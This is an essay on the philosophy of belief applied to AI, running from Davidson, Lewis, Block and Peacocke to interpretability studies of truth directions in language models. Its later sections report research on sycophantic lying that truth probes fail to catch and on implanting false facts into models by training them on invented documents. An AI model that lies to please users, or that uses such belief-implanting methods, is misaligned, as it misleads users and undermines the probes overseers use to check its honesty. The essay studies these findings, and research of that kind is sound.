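In Davidson's 1963 example, a man moves his hand when he wants to swat a fly, relieve a cramp and wave to a friend, but he may be acting only on the wish to wave. Davidson held that the desire the man acts on is the one that causes the movement. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Davidson thought that only a causal account could explain how someone can have many reasons but act on just one.

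A person's own account may not settle which reason they acted on. In one of Davidson's examples, someone poisons Charles, wanting both to save him pain and to get him out of the way. The poisoner may sincerely but wrongly say that he acted out of mercy.

The case for giving internals a larger role then runs as follows.

1. Anything that has beliefs and desires can act on one of its reasons while having others.
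2. The reason it acts on is the one that causes the action.
3. Which reason causes the action depends on what happens inside it.
4. So if nothing inside a system could make one reason rather than another the cause of what it does, the system has no beliefs or desires.

*Actions, Reasons, and Motivational Strength* challenges the support for premise 2. To explain why the man acted on one reason rather than another, a defender of the causal view has to add that some desires are stronger than others. But opponents can also say that he acted on his strongest desire, so the question becomes which side can better explain what strength is. Davidson's side seems to have the advantage, since it is hard to say what makes a desire strong without mentioning its tendency to make people act, but opponents might find another way.

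Davidson admitted that a mental state can cause an action without being the reason for it. Suppose a father intends to meet his daughter at a certain restaurant on her birthday, which he thinks is tomorrow. He goes there today to book a table and runs into her, and her birthday turns out to be today. His intention caused him to do what he intended, but he did it by luck. Davidson doubted that anyone could define intentional action using only the notions of event, cause and intention. If he was right, researchers who traced an action to an inner cause would still have to judge whether the system had acted for that reason.

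We can often discover which reason mattered without looking inside the system. Suppose a user tells a chatbot that the bridge is closed and that she loves boats, and it recommends the ferry. A researcher can rerun the conversation from scratch twice, once without the remark about boats and once without the remark about the closure. If the chatbot recommends the bridge only when the closure is left out, the closure made the difference. But if either remark would have been enough, the chatbot will recommend the ferry both times, and the test won't show whether it originally relied on the closure, the boats or both. The researcher would then have to trace how each remark affected the activations that led to the recommendation.

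So Davidson can't say that a system's insides are irrelevant to whether it has beliefs, but he can keep the requirement modest. In 1963 he suggested that the laws behind reasons and actions might classify events in neurological, chemical or physical terms, so nobody should expect to find a component in the man's brain that corresponds to wanting to wave. Failing to find one would not show that nothing distinguished waving from swatting. To show that, researchers would have to rule out every physical difference that could have made one reason the cause. This would be very difficult in a brain, but it might be easier in a small network like the one that stored sixteen sentences.

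### Davidson's interpreter and Lewis's

In 1974 *Synthese* published papers by Davidson and David Lewis on how an interpreter could work out what a stranger believes and means. Davidson's paper, *Belief and the basis of meaning*, argues that the interpreter's evidence cannot include detailed information about the speaker's beliefs and intentions. Like the linguist who hears "Gavagai", she must rely only on the speaker's words, actions and circumstances.

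Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, gives his interpreter much more information. She starts with all the physical facts about a man called Karl, including his movements, the charge and mass of every particle in him, his physical history, and which of these facts depend on which others. From these she has to work out what he believes, desires and means. Stalnaker, in *Lewis on Intentionality*, says that Lewis's paper began as a response to Davidson. But Lewis wanted to know how the physical facts determine the facts about Karl's mind, and his interpreter only dramatizes that question. He was not asking how anyone finds out about other people.

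Lewis thought that common sense supplies the principles that connect the two sets of facts. He listed six. Under one, a version of charity, the interpreter should ascribe to Karl the beliefs she would have had with his evidence, including the mistakes. Under another, Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for his movements, so that if his arm goes up, he should have attitudes that make this a good thing to do. The others mostly concern his language, such as the principle that what he is disposed to say should normally match what he believes. Lewis wrote that Karl might turn out to have no beliefs, but that if he has any, they must more or less fit the principles. He also held that scientific discoveries that go beyond common sense must stay out of the principles, "on pain of changing the subject". Davidson made the same charge against strict psychophysical laws.

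Lewis's interpreter knows everything about Karl's neurons but needs little of that knowledge to apply these principles, which concern Karl's movements, his dispositions to speak, and the evidence he has received. If two Karls were alike in all these respects but differed internally, the principles would seem to support attributing the same beliefs to both. So in 1974 Lewis and Davidson disagreed less about which evidence matters than their starting points suggest.

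The difference grew in Lewis's *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983). He now thought it a mistake to interpret Karl in isolation, and he explained why using a pocket calculator, the Texas Instruments 58C. A certain hardware state amounts to having the number 6099241494 in register 17 because of what that state does in calculators of this model. Lewis held that a calculator in this state still has the number in its register even if a factory defect prevents the state from having its usual effects. Similarly, Karl might believe that he is a fool although nothing he does suggests it, because he is in the state that plays the role of this belief in most people. Lewis suggested identifying certain attitudes with certain partial physical states.

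If Lewis is right, a finding about Karl's brain can be part of what makes it true that he has a particular belief. It could even outweigh his behaviour, provided he is an exception among his kind. For Davidson, if the beliefs suggested by a brain scan made no sense of anything Karl said or did, that would only show that the scan was an unreliable guide to his beliefs.

The proposal depends on what Karl's kind is. Lewis admitted that this may be unclear and that, if so, Karl's attitudes are partly indeterminate. He also allowed that human brains might differ so much that the relevant kind contained only Karl and other possible versions of him. The difficulty would be at least as great for a chatbot. Its kind might include only the copies that share its weights, or every network built to the same design, and a pattern that functioned as a belief in the copies might not do so in the other networks.

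Lewis's 1974 starting point is compatible with mental anomalism. It presupposes only that two Karls could not be physically alike and mentally different, which is the supervenience that Davidson accepted. The 1983 proposal is much harder to reconcile with anomalism. If believing that the bridge is closed is, in human beings, a certain partial brain state, then every human being in that state believes that the bridge is closed. Davidson would insist that an interpreter might always find a reason to deny that some person in that state has the belief. In *Reduction of Mind* (1994), Lewis called himself a reductive materialist and restated his 1966 argument that mental states are the physical states that occupy certain causal roles, but he now accepted that the occupant might fit its role imperfectly. Davidson could welcome this as an admission that everyday psychology is hedged, but he could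 not accept identifying mental kinds with physical kinds.

### Fitting the stereotype

In a 2002 paper, the American philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel proposed that to believe something is to fit, closely enough, the stereotype of someone who believes it. His account requires no particular inner state for belief. The stereotype is a cluster of dispositions to act, feel and infer in certain ways. Someone who believes that a bridge is closed will tend to say so if asked, take another route, feel surprised if she sees a lorry crossing it, and conclude that the café on the far side will be quiet. Each disposition holds only other things being equal, since she might, for example, keep quiet about the closure to play a trick on a friend.

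In one of Schwitzgebel's later examples, Ben reads in an email that the bridge on his way to work is closed, and the next morning he absent-mindedly drives towards it as usual. Schwitzgebel thinks it would be wrong to insist either that Ben believes the bridge is closed or that he doesn't. Ben fits part of the stereotype for that belief, and once we have described which part, there is no further fact to discover. We could describe a chatbot in the same way, since it may say that the bridge is closed and plan a detour yet lack the feelings that belong to the stereotype. On this view, the question of whether a system has beliefs need not have a yes-or-no answer.

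Internals play much the same role in Schwitzgebel's view as in Davidson's. They matter to whether somebody has beliefs only because they produce the dispositions, and they can be evidence about untested dispositions, as a crack in a plate is evidence of how it would break. But unlike Davidson, Schwitzgebel doesn't require a largely rational pattern for having beliefs.

His view is compatible with mental anomalism but doesn't imply it. The dispositions have exceptions, nobody can say exactly how closely a believer must fit the stereotype, and some of the dispositions, such as feeling surprised, are themselves mental. This gives no reason to expect a strict law from brain states to beliefs. But someone could accept all of it and still think strict laws link brain states to the dispositions, so Davidson would need a separate argument to rule out such laws.

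### Davidson on Turing's test

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a woman and a computer, both out of sight, and has to decide which is which. Turing predicted that by 2000 a computer would have at least a 30 per cent chance of fooling an average interrogator after five minutes of questioning.

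In *Turing's Test*, a 1990 essay, Davidson considers how well this game detects thought. He first removes the competition with a woman, because it rewards tricks. Even a pebble connected to the terminal might score well if the interrogator took it for "an especially truculent woman". In Davidson's version, the interrogator questions a single object and has to decide whether it is thinking. If the object replies in perfect English and seems to know a lot about the world, Davidson agrees that thought must be responsible for the replies, but the thought may be the programmer's. The interrogator can't tell whether the object means anything by its words, because he can't see how it connects them with things in the world.

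Davidson therefore lets the interrogator see the object and watch how it deals with the things it talks about. Even this may not be enough, because a computer with a camera might be programmed to print "That's a dog" whenever a dog comes into view. When a person says this, we rightly assume that she learned the word by meeting dogs. Davidson imagines cogs, animals that look exactly like dogs but are not dogs. Someone who learned the word "dog" only from cogs would mean *cog* by it, even if she reacted to dogs exactly as we do. A computer that has had no dealings with dogs can't mean *dog*, and Davidson sees no reason to think that it means anything. He concludes that thought requires a certain kind of history.

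Davidson's doubt about computers concerns what is outside them, not what is inside. He complains that Turing let the interrogator observe too little of a computer's surroundings and its relations to them. He says a thinking artefact would have to resemble a person physically in important ways, because it must be able to respond to the same things as its interpreter, and in ways the interpreter can see. He also says that nothing in his argument shows that a computer couldn't think. If he is right, a researcher who knew every weight and activation in a chatbot would still need to know how the network came to have them.

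Today's chatbots can explain what a flight is and where Turin is, so they come much closer than the airline's computer to having the background that Davidson demanded. But a chatbot trained only on text has learned about dogs without ever encountering one. People also learn about many things they have never encountered, such as Napoleon, but Davidson could answer that they already have other words that they learned from things around them. He did not say how much of this direct contact a thinker needs, and he thought that the capacity for thought comes in degrees, as it does in a growing child.

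In *Davidson on Turing*, Kuczynski (2005) agrees with Davidson that behaving like a thinker is not enough to make a machine one, but objects that a lack of causal contact deprives a machine only of some concepts, not of thought. He argues that a brain kept alive in a vat could still dream, and that dreaming is a kind of thinking. The brain could not think about Socrates, because it has never had any connection with him, but it could understand what a leg is, because this requires only knowing what legs do. It could also be as good at mathematics as anyone else. On this view, a system's causal history affects which beliefs it can have but does not settle whether it has any.

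Davidson might reply that the example seems plausible because we think of human brains that have had bodies. The activity of a brain that had never had any contact with the world would less obviously amount to a dream about legs. Kuczynski anticipates the objection that such a brain could grasp no propositions. He answers that we should then stop defining intelligence as the ability to handle propositions, since Einstein's brain in a vat would surely not be stupid. This may be a good point about intelligence, but belief is an attitude to a proposition, so a system that could grasp no propositions would have no beliefs, however intelligent it was.

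Kuczynski's objection is more persuasive for subjects like arithmetic, where it is hard to see what contact with objects would add. If he is right about these subjects, a chatbot that had never had contact with a bridge might still believe that seven is prime.

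## Systems that behave alike but differ inside

Davidson based his doubt that a computer could mean anything by "dog" on the computer's history. Two thought experiments from the early 1980s concern a system's inner workings. In each, a system behaves exactly as a sensible person would, and the philosopher who devised the example claims that anyone who learned how the system works would see that it has no thoughts. If either philosopher is right, a finding about a system's inner workings could show that it has no thoughts, however reasonably it behaves.

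### Every conversation on tape

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block (1981) attacked the view, which he traced to Turing's test, that something is intelligent if it has the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says to it. Block used "intelligent" to mean having thought or reason at all, not being clever. The word "capacity" allows for people who can think but don't show it because they are paralysed or pretending to be stupid. Philosophers already knew that an actor can pretend to be in pain, but it is much harder to see how something that could not think could pretend perfectly, on every subject, that it could.

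Block described a machine that would do this in typed conversations of up to an hour. The number of possible conversations is finite, because English has a finite number of words and a typist can type only so many sentences in an hour. Block imagines that a huge team of programmers lists every conversation in which one party's contributions are all sensible. They might base that party's replies on what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. They record the list on tape, and the machine works as follows.

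1. An interrogator types a sentence, A.
2. The machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B.
3. The interrogator types another sentence, C.
4. The machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one at random and prints its fourth sentence, and so on.

In another version, the programmers arrange the sentences as a branching tree, with one reply for each thing the interrogator might type at each point.

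If the interrogator types "The bridge is closed, so how do I get to the market?", the machine might print "Take the ferry, dear." It will reply just as sensibly to anything else, but Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because if it prints a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it, a doctrine he calls psychologism. He says in a footnote that the machine has no mental states, so he would also deny that it has beliefs.

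Block estimated the size of the tape using George Miller's figure of about 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of 20 words. He supposed that 10¹⁵ of these make sense, a number he admitted was arbitrary, and that an hour's conversation contains about 100 of them. That gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰, or 10¹⁵⁰⁰, conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe.

Davidson wanted the interrogator to watch how an object deals with the things around it, but Block thinks a robot could pass that test by the same method. He imagines Martians whose eyes work like film cameras and send the brain a series of pictures made of black and white dots. Nobody would call the Martians unintelligent for that reason, yet only finitely many series of such pictures are possible in a given time. If a robot had eyes like these and its other senses were equally coarse, programmers could in principle list everything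 it might sense and store a sensible movement for each case.

### A body run from Mars

In 1983 the British philosopher Christopher Peacocke imagined The Body, a human body with its brain removed, a case Byrne describes in *Interpretivism*. A computer on Mars controls The Body using a vast but finite set of conditionals that specify what a typical human would do, given a certain past and certain present stimulation. The Body would stop at a closure notice, turn round and head for the ferry, just as the woman did. Peacocke held that it is "just a Martian marionette" with no propositional attitudes.

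Applied to belief, both examples count against the same principle:

- Anything that behaves as a rational believer would, and would go on doing so whatever happened to it, has beliefs.

Davidson comes close to accepting this. Byrne quotes him as saying that what a fully informed interpreter could know about a speaker's meanings and beliefs is "all there is to learn". But Davidson also required a certain kind of history, and he agreed that finding a radio receiver inside Art would remove the temptation to credit Art with thoughts. So a Davidsonian could reply in several ways.

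### Accepting that they have beliefs

One reply is that both systems have beliefs, because what they say and do forms a rational pattern. Davidson was willing to credit a silicon Dennett with thoughts, which gives this reply some support.

This reply is more plausible for The Body than it first seems. Byrne finds Peacocke's verdict debatable. He asks us to imagine the computer shrunk to the size of a brain and placed inside The Body. He thinks this change should not affect our opinion of The Body's mental life, yet with the computer in its skull, The Body looks much less like a puppet. Peacocke's example is therefore persuasive partly because the computer is far away on Mars, which seems irrelevant.

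A smaller computer would still contain the stored list, which is what makes Block's machine seem thoughtless. Block compares the machine to a person who speaks only English and has memorized replies in Chinese. If this man writes in Chinese that the ferry leaves at noon, he doesn't know that he has written about a ferry. A Davidsonian can explain this case without looking inside the man, since his answers in English would show that he doesn't understand the Chinese. But the tape machine has no other language in which its answers could show this. A Davidsonian who accepts the principle must say that the machine believes what it prints, although it does even less with the sentences than the man does. This position is consistent, but few people will find it credible, and it is hard to reconcile with what Davidson said about Art's radio.

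### Denying that such a machine could exist

A Davidsonian could instead object that the tape would not fit in the universe, so no researcher will ever find one inside a chatbot. Block answers that the view he attacks is a claim about what intelligence is, so a machine that is merely logically possible is enough to refute it. The principle about belief is also meant to apply to anything that could exist, so the objection fails here too.

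The tree's size also depends on the length of the conversation. To answer a single question, a tree would need one reply for each of Block's 10¹⁵ sentences. At about 120 characters each, the replies would take up 120,000 terabytes, which a very large data centre could store. Two questions would require 10³⁰ replies, which no data centre could store. Block thinks that clever engineering might postpone the problem, for example by using Basic English, which has only 850 words, or by combining a small tree with tricks like those of Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychiatrist by responding to key words such as "father".

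Sensible replies are still evidence about a system's insides. There are too many possible hour-long conversations for any tape to hold, so a system that converses freely for an hour must be doing something other than looking up whole conversations. This gives us good reason not to suspect that other people are tape machines, but it doesn't rescue the principle, because behaviour is then only a sign of the right sort of processing.

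Daniel Dennett, who responded to an early version of Block's paper at a conference in 1978, suggested amending the definition so that a system is intelligent only if it responds sensibly without a search that grows exponentially as the conversation gets longer. Block pointed out that this is a condition on what happens inside the system, so accepting it means conceding his main point.

This reply doesn't help against remote control, which requires no list. People already fly drones from other continents, and a human operator with a good enough radio link could control a body the same way.

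### Whose replies are they?

A better reply is that learning how a system works can change how we interpret what it does. An interpreter tries to make sense of a person's actions, so she has to know which actions are that person's. If sensible answers come out of a two-way radio, she credits them to whoever is speaking at the other end. Once she learns about the receiver inside Art, she likewise credits the answers that come through it to whoever is sending them.

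The reply also fits Block's story about Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once. Jones copies each grandmaster's moves against the other, so they are really playing each other. Anyone who finds this out will stop explaining his moves by his beliefs about chess and explain them by his belief that copying will work. Jones still has beliefs, but the interpreter had credited him with the wrong ones.

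The tape machine is less like a radio than it seems. As Block notes, someone at the other end of a radio hears the question, whereas the programmers finished their work before the interrogator typed anything. A programmer who wrote "Take the ferry, dear" was imagining Aunt Bertha and may know nothing about today's bridge, so the sentence is more like a line in a play than advice. An interpreter who learns this can stop treating the replies as the machine's assertions without having to treat them as the programmer's.

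But Block would say the machine was just as unintelligent if the tape had come into existence by cosmic accident. In that case nobody wrote the replies, so the interpreter can't credit them to anyone else. Davidson could still deny that the machine means anything, because its words have no suitable history, but he would then be relying on its past rather than on how it works.

Byrne raises another difficulty for the view that The Body lacks beliefs because thinking Martians control it. To apply this view, an interpreter must first know whether the Martians think. They might be puppets of Venusians, who might be puppets of Plutonians. This is a serious problem for a theory on which an ideal interpreter starts with no facts about anyone's mind. It matters less for ordinary interpreters, who could trace Art's signals to a sender and talk to her. So appealing to a controlling thinker works well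 when there is one, but it can't explain what is wrong with the accidental tape.

### Reasons have to cause actions

The remaining reply uses Davidson's claim that the reason someone acts on is the one that causes the action. Suppose the tape machine, like the chatbot, recommends the ferry to a user who has mentioned both the closure and her love of boats. Asking which remark the machine relied on would be pointless, because the only explanation for its recommendation is that the conversation so far matched an entry on the tape whose next sentence was about the ferry.

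The machine's answers to different questions are also independent in a way that a person's are not. Someone who believes that the bridge is closed will advise against driving and expect the café on the far side to be quiet. If she learns that the bridge has reopened, both answers will change, because both depended on one belief. On the tape, the two answers are separate entries that agree only because the programmers made them agree, and erasing one would not change the other.

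In the tree version, the machine moves to a certain branch once the user has typed that the bridge is closed, and being on that branch helps to cause every later reply. Someone could therefore count being on that branch as the machine's belief that the bridge is closed. The same position would then also have to be its belief about the boats, its wish to be helpful and every other attitude it has, so nothing in the machine could make the closure rather than the boats the reason for a reply. If having beliefs requires that one reason can be at work without another, the machine has none, and the same is true of a machine whose tree came about by accident.

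The strength of this reply depends on how separate the causes must be. In *Reduction of Mind*, Lewis applies the standards of rationality to the inner state that causes a person's behaviour instead of to the whole person. That state is the system of beliefs and desires that best makes sense of the behaviour it tends to cause. But Lewis treats the whole system as the basic unit and leaves open whether it divides into separate beliefs, so the machine's entire tree, plus its current position, might meet his condition. *Varieties of Interpretationism about Belief and Desire* discusses a stricter condition from the philosopher Robert Williams, on which someone has a given core belief only if they are in a distinct, repeatable inner state that plays the role of belief, and the most rationalizing interpretation gives that state the right content. The tape machine fails this test because it never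 returns to the same position during a conversation. But a human brain might fail it too, if it stored everything together as Ramsey's network did.

Davidson's own requirement falls in between. It requires only some physical difference between acting on one reason and acting on another. The tape machine lacks this difference, so this is the best of the four replies to Block. But The Body could still have beliefs in some versions of the story. If the computer on Mars worked through the consequences of a bridge closure much as a person does, its reasons might well cause The Body's movements, and it would be odd to deny The Body beliefs because of where the computer is.

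### Findings that count without a strict law

On both of the last two replies, a finding about a system's insides can overturn the judgement that it has beliefs, without any strict psychophysical law. An interpreter who discovers the tape can reason that words copied from a list are poor evidence of what the copier thinks. That generalization has exceptions, since a minister who reads out a speech she wrote herself probably believes most of it. To decide whether a case is an exception, the interpreter has to consider which account makes the best sense of everything she knows, including the tape. A juror who learns that a lawyer coached a witness will judge her testimony differently, although no strict law links coaching with insincerity.

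Even if "No machine that merely looks up its replies has beliefs" has no exceptions, it is not the kind of strict psychophysical law that Davidson rules out. His third principle, as he first stated it, excludes only strict laws by which someone could predict or explain mental events, and no one could predict or explain a mental event from a statement that certain things have none. If he had to deny every statement of this sort, his theory would be in trouble regardless of Block's argument, because "No single electron has beliefs" presumably has no exceptions either.

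### Disqualifying without qualifying

Block argues that even if some processes rule out belief, believers needn't all share a process that makes them believers. He imagines that humans have traded, argued and shared films with Martians for years when psychologists discover that Martian minds work quite differently. He compares the difference to two designs for a machine that draws conclusions from English sentences. One applies its rules directly to the English, while the other first translates the sentences into an artificial language in which the rules are simpler. Block thinks it would be crude chauvinism to conclude that the Martians had never been intelligent. His psychologism requires only that at least one kind of processing can't produce intelligent behaviour.

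Marathon organizers make a similar distinction. They disqualify a runner who covered part of the course by bus, whatever her time, but they don't require any particular stride. They can also disqualify her without having a complete list of ways to cheat.

Block doubts that such a list would have a common theme, even if it covered only unintelligent systems that behave intelligently. Besides the tape machine, he describes a computer that works out what you would do by calculating the path of every particle in your body. It solves the same equations over and over, so it needs no enormous stock of replies. He thinks the computer would only mimic your thinking, but admits he has not fully argued for this. A Davidsonian who requires reasons to be causes might disagree. The states that represent your neurons affect one another much as your neurons do, so the closure could influence the computer's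 calculations separately from the boats.

Block does say that intelligence requires a certain "richness" of processing, though he wishes he could say more about what this is. Even if someone spelled it out, it would be a minimum requirement for thinking, which things that don't think might also meet. A weather-forecasting program does very complicated processing, but few people would say that it believes it will rain.

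A researcher who shows that a chatbot doesn't work like Block's tape machine has removed one reason to deny that it has beliefs, but hasn't shown that it has any. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) discusses a similar but more modest sceptical argument, that language models rely on memorized text and shallow shortcuts. Goldstein and Levinstein reject this argument without concluding that the models have beliefs.

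## What studies of language-model internals show about belief

A chatbot that doesn't look up its replies may still have nothing inside it that works as a belief. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2025) set out what researchers would have to find inside a language model before it made sense to say they had found a belief. They look inside because the usual ways of measuring belief work badly on these systems. An economist can learn which of two events a person thinks more likely by offering her a dollar if the one she picks happens. A language model can't receive the dollar and may not care about money, but researchers have full access to its network.

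Herrmann and Levinstein look for a state in the model that marks sentences as true or false and helps determine the model's output. They accept that many theories of belief don't require such a state; Davidson's is one. If researchers searched and found no such state, Herrmann and Levinstein would conclude only that it isn't very useful to describe language models as having beliefs.

### Four conditions

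Researchers use a decoder, usually a probe, to read internal states that might be beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein set four conditions for counting such a state as belief-like. A state can meet these conditions to varying degrees.

- Accuracy: the decoded beliefs are mostly true on subjects where we would expect the model to have true beliefs.
- Coherence: the decoded beliefs are largely consistent, survive rewording, and extend to combinations of sentences. A decoder that works on "Paris is in France" and on "Proust was a French author" should also work on the two joined by "and".
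- Uniformity: the same decoder works on different subjects, such as the locations of cities and the sizes of numbers.
- Use: the model tends to use the state, in a role appropriate for belief, to determine its output.

Coherence is a rational constraint in Davidson's sense. Herrmann and Levinstein cite his view that isolated "beliefs" that don't fit together would not really be beliefs, and say their coherence condition plays a similar role.

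The accuracy requirement comes from the principle of charity. An interpreter of a foreign speaker starts with obvious matters, such as whether there are chairs in the room, rather than contested ones like monetary policy. Researchers likewise have to test a decoder on settled facts. But people can be reasonable and wrong, so accuracy is not quite a standard of rationality. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring reasonable beliefs instead, which would be closer to Lewis's version of charity. They decided against this because it is hard to say which falsehoods a model should reasonably believe after training on much of the internet, and because true beliefs do more to explain why a model succeeds.

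The use condition resembles Davidson's requirement that the reason someone acts on must cause the action. Use alone is a causal condition, but requiring that it be "appropriate for belief" reintroduces rationality. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that an honest model and a deceitful one would both do better with more true beliefs but would print different things. To judge whether a model uses a state as a belief, a researcher therefore needs some idea of what the model is trying to do.

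Davidson has no counterpart to Herrmann and Levinstein's uniformity requirement. They call the requirement pragmatic, since a decoder that worked only on cities would not help find out what a model believes about medicine. They grant that a model without a uniform state might still track the truth piecemeal. Davidson never expected beliefs to share a physical kind, so for him a lack of uniformity would make beliefs harder to measure but would not be evidence against them.

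Another difference is that Davidson asks whether a person's attitudes, taken together, form a largely rational pattern, whereas Herrmann and Levinstein ask this of whatever a decoder reads. If a chatbot reasoned sensibly about the bridge throughout a long conversation while a probe gave contradictory readings, Davidson would attribute the contradictions to the probe.

### Classifiers that failed on "not"

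In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained classifiers on a language model's activations to tell true sentences from false ones, and the classifiers scored well. The sentences included "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly", but no negations such as "Penguins cannot fly". When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, depending on the layer and the training method. This happened even though they had trained the classifiers on other negated sentences.

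A probe's high accuracy can mislead because many other properties correlate with truth in any set of settled facts. Suppose a researcher collects 500 true statements, 490 of which people often repeat online, and 500 false ones that people hardly ever repeat. A probe that detected only whether people often repeat a statement would score about 99 per cent, but it would classify a popular myth as true, such as the claim that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon.

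A more recent study, *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), shows how the failure depends on the depth of the layer. It measures probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen true sentence above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. Probes trained on simple factual sentences were nearly perfect on sentences of the same kind from layer 4 onwards. On the negated versions, probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC close to 0, which means they almost always scored false sentences above true ones. This reversal disappeared in the middle layers.

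A probe's fitted numbers pick out a direction in the space of possible activations. Researchers call it a truth direction if it separates true from false sentences. According to Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Bürger and colleagues concluded that language models have two truth directions, one that corresponds to truth in general and one that is sensitive to polarity (whether the sentence is negated).

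Some simple algebra shows how a probe could then be exactly wrong. Let t be +1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one, and let p be +1 for a plain sentence and −1 for a negated one. Suppose the activations contain one quantity equal to t and another equal to t × p, and a probe combines them with weights g and h:

score = g·t + h·t·p

On plain sentences p is 1, so the score is (g + h)t. The probe is then always right as long as g + h is positive, so training on plain sentences alone does not favor either t or t × p. On negated sentences the score is (g − h)t. The probe is always right if g is larger than h and always wrong if h is larger. If they are equal, every negated sentence scores zero. The quantity t × p is positive when the sentence would be true without its "not". An early layer might carry this quantity more strongly because the network has already combined "Paris", "capital"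 and "Italy" but has not yet applied the "not". This explanation is simplified, but it fits the pattern of results.

These studies bear on the content question, but using them to answer it requires assuming part of the answer. The researchers labelled each sentence as true or false, not as believed or disbelieved, so anyone who treats the probe's output as a reading of belief has to apply the principle of charity again and assume that the model believes the true sentences. That assumption is safe for the capital of France, if the model has beliefs at all. The researchers also relied on a rational norm when they counted the readings as wrong, namely that anyone who believes that Paris is the capital of France should reject "Paris is not the capital of France".

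The failure on negations shows that the classifiers tested had not found a general marker of truth, but such a marker may still exist.

### Changing the marker

Also in 2023, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark looked for a truth direction and then tested whether the model used it. They asked a model whether statements such as "Paris is in France" were true or false, and recorded the probabilities it gave to the words "True" and "False". They then replaced what seemed to encode truth in the activations with what seemed to encode falsity, or the reverse, and measured the probabilities again. If such changes systematically spoil the model's answers, the model was probably using the altered state. Friedman and Duede report that these interventions could change whether a model treated a statement as true or false, and that Marks and Tegmark found a clear linear structure only in sufficiently large models.

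Marks and Tegmark also found evidence against a uniform representation of truth. The truth direction seemed to differ between plain and negated statements about cities, and one hypothesis they considered was that models represent the truth of various types of statement without a single truth feature. Probes worked better at later layers as statements became more complex, as they would if the network assessed A, then B, then "A and B".

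Of all the probe studies, these interventions bear most directly on the location question, because they identify activations at particular layers that affect a particular answer. But a researcher who says that the altered activations were the model's judgement that Paris is in France must still interpret the printed word "True" as an answer to her question, not merely as a likely next word.

### Truth, lies and flattery

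*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) tests whether a direction found with one type of truth also works for others. It trained probes on five types of truth in Llama-3.3-70B, a language model from Meta. Probes trained on any one type worked well on the other four, but they transferred only selectively to earlier tests of honesty and failed to detect sycophantic lies, in which a model says what the user wants to hear. Probes trained on all the types at once did well on everything, so some directions cover both truth and flattery, but a researcher who starts with plain facts may not find them.

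The paper traces part of the gap to the training that turns base models into chatbots. Probes transferred between ordinary truth and sycophancy much better in base models, and the later training seems to move sycophantic lying away from the other types of lying in activation space.

An answer is a lie only if the speaker believes otherwise, so the probes may not have missed anything the chatbot knew. Suppose a chatbot says that a bridge is closed, a user insists that it is open, and the chatbot then agrees with her. The chatbot may be lying to please her, it may have changed its mind, or it may never have had a settled view. If it changed its mind, a probe that finds no sign of a lie is right. Researchers studying lies therefore have to determine what the model believed in many of their examples before they can measure how well a probe works, and they normally do this by comparing what the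 model says in different circumstances.

### Putting a false fact into a model

Researchers can also try to give a model a belief and then test whether it behaves like the model's other beliefs. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, did this with 24 false facts, mostly in Llama 3.3 70B. The facts ranged from plausible news, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group of countries, to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. Another was that people normally bake cakes at 450°F rather than 350°F.

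They compared three methods. One was to state the fact in a persuasive prompt. Another was to edit the weights directly, and the last was to train the model further on 40,000 invented documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that took the fact for granted. (They mixed in 40,000 ordinary web pages so that the model would not bring the fact up everywhere.)

Slocum and colleagues tested three aspects of what they call belief depth. To test generality, they asked the model for code for a smart oven, safety rules for a commercial kitchen, or an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget, without mentioning the implanted fact. To test robustness, they told the model that it had just been trained on something false, or had a second language model argue against the fact over four turns. They also used probes to compare the model's internal representations of the fact with those of ordinary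 truths.

Directly editing the weights worked badly throughout. Prompting and document training both led models to use the false fact in tasks only indirectly related to it. When challenged, prompted models often dropped the fact, while document-trained models usually defended it and cited supporting details from the invented documents. Letting document-trained models reason for longer, up to about 1,200 tokens, made almost no difference.

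Truth probes did not show this contrast. Slocum and colleagues trained probes on 200 general-knowledge questions and applied them to the implanted facts. After either prompting or document training, the probes mostly classified the false statement as true and the corresponding true one as false, except for the most absurd facts. A researcher with only these readings would have thought that both methods worked about equally well. The models' answers under pressure revealed that the prompted ones held the fact loosely.

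A stricter test used a smaller model in which the researchers had implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones. They trained probes on these and on 20 facts they had not implanted, each time leaving out one of the 60 subjects and testing the probe on it. The probes identified most of the implanted falsehoods but missed all of those set after the model's training data ended and three of the five about plausible recent events.

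Slocum and colleagues warn that a model may represent a fact differently without disbelieving it. They found that one such probe responded to features for hypothetical scenarios and for how normal a text seemed. The invented documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probe may have responded to that difference.

The most absurd facts were hard to implant by any method. Davidson's holism would lead us to expect this, because an inverse cube law conflicts with much of what a physics student believes, whereas the BRICS story conflicts with very little. A simpler explanation is that the training data contained far more text against the inverse cube law. The experiments don't distinguish between the two explanations.

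One model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems but called it false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. The model resembles a driver who had read that a bridge was closed but drove towards it anyway. Describing when the model relies on the law may be more useful than asking whether it really believes it.

These experiments bear on the content question, and they rely on interpretation in two ways. Another language model, Claude 4 Sonnet, judged whether each reply fitted the false fact or the true one, and the researchers excluded ambiguous replies. Comparing the implanted information with "genuine knowledge" also assumes that the model has knowledge. Someone who thinks that language models believe nothing could accept every result and say that the implanted information behaves much like the model's other information.

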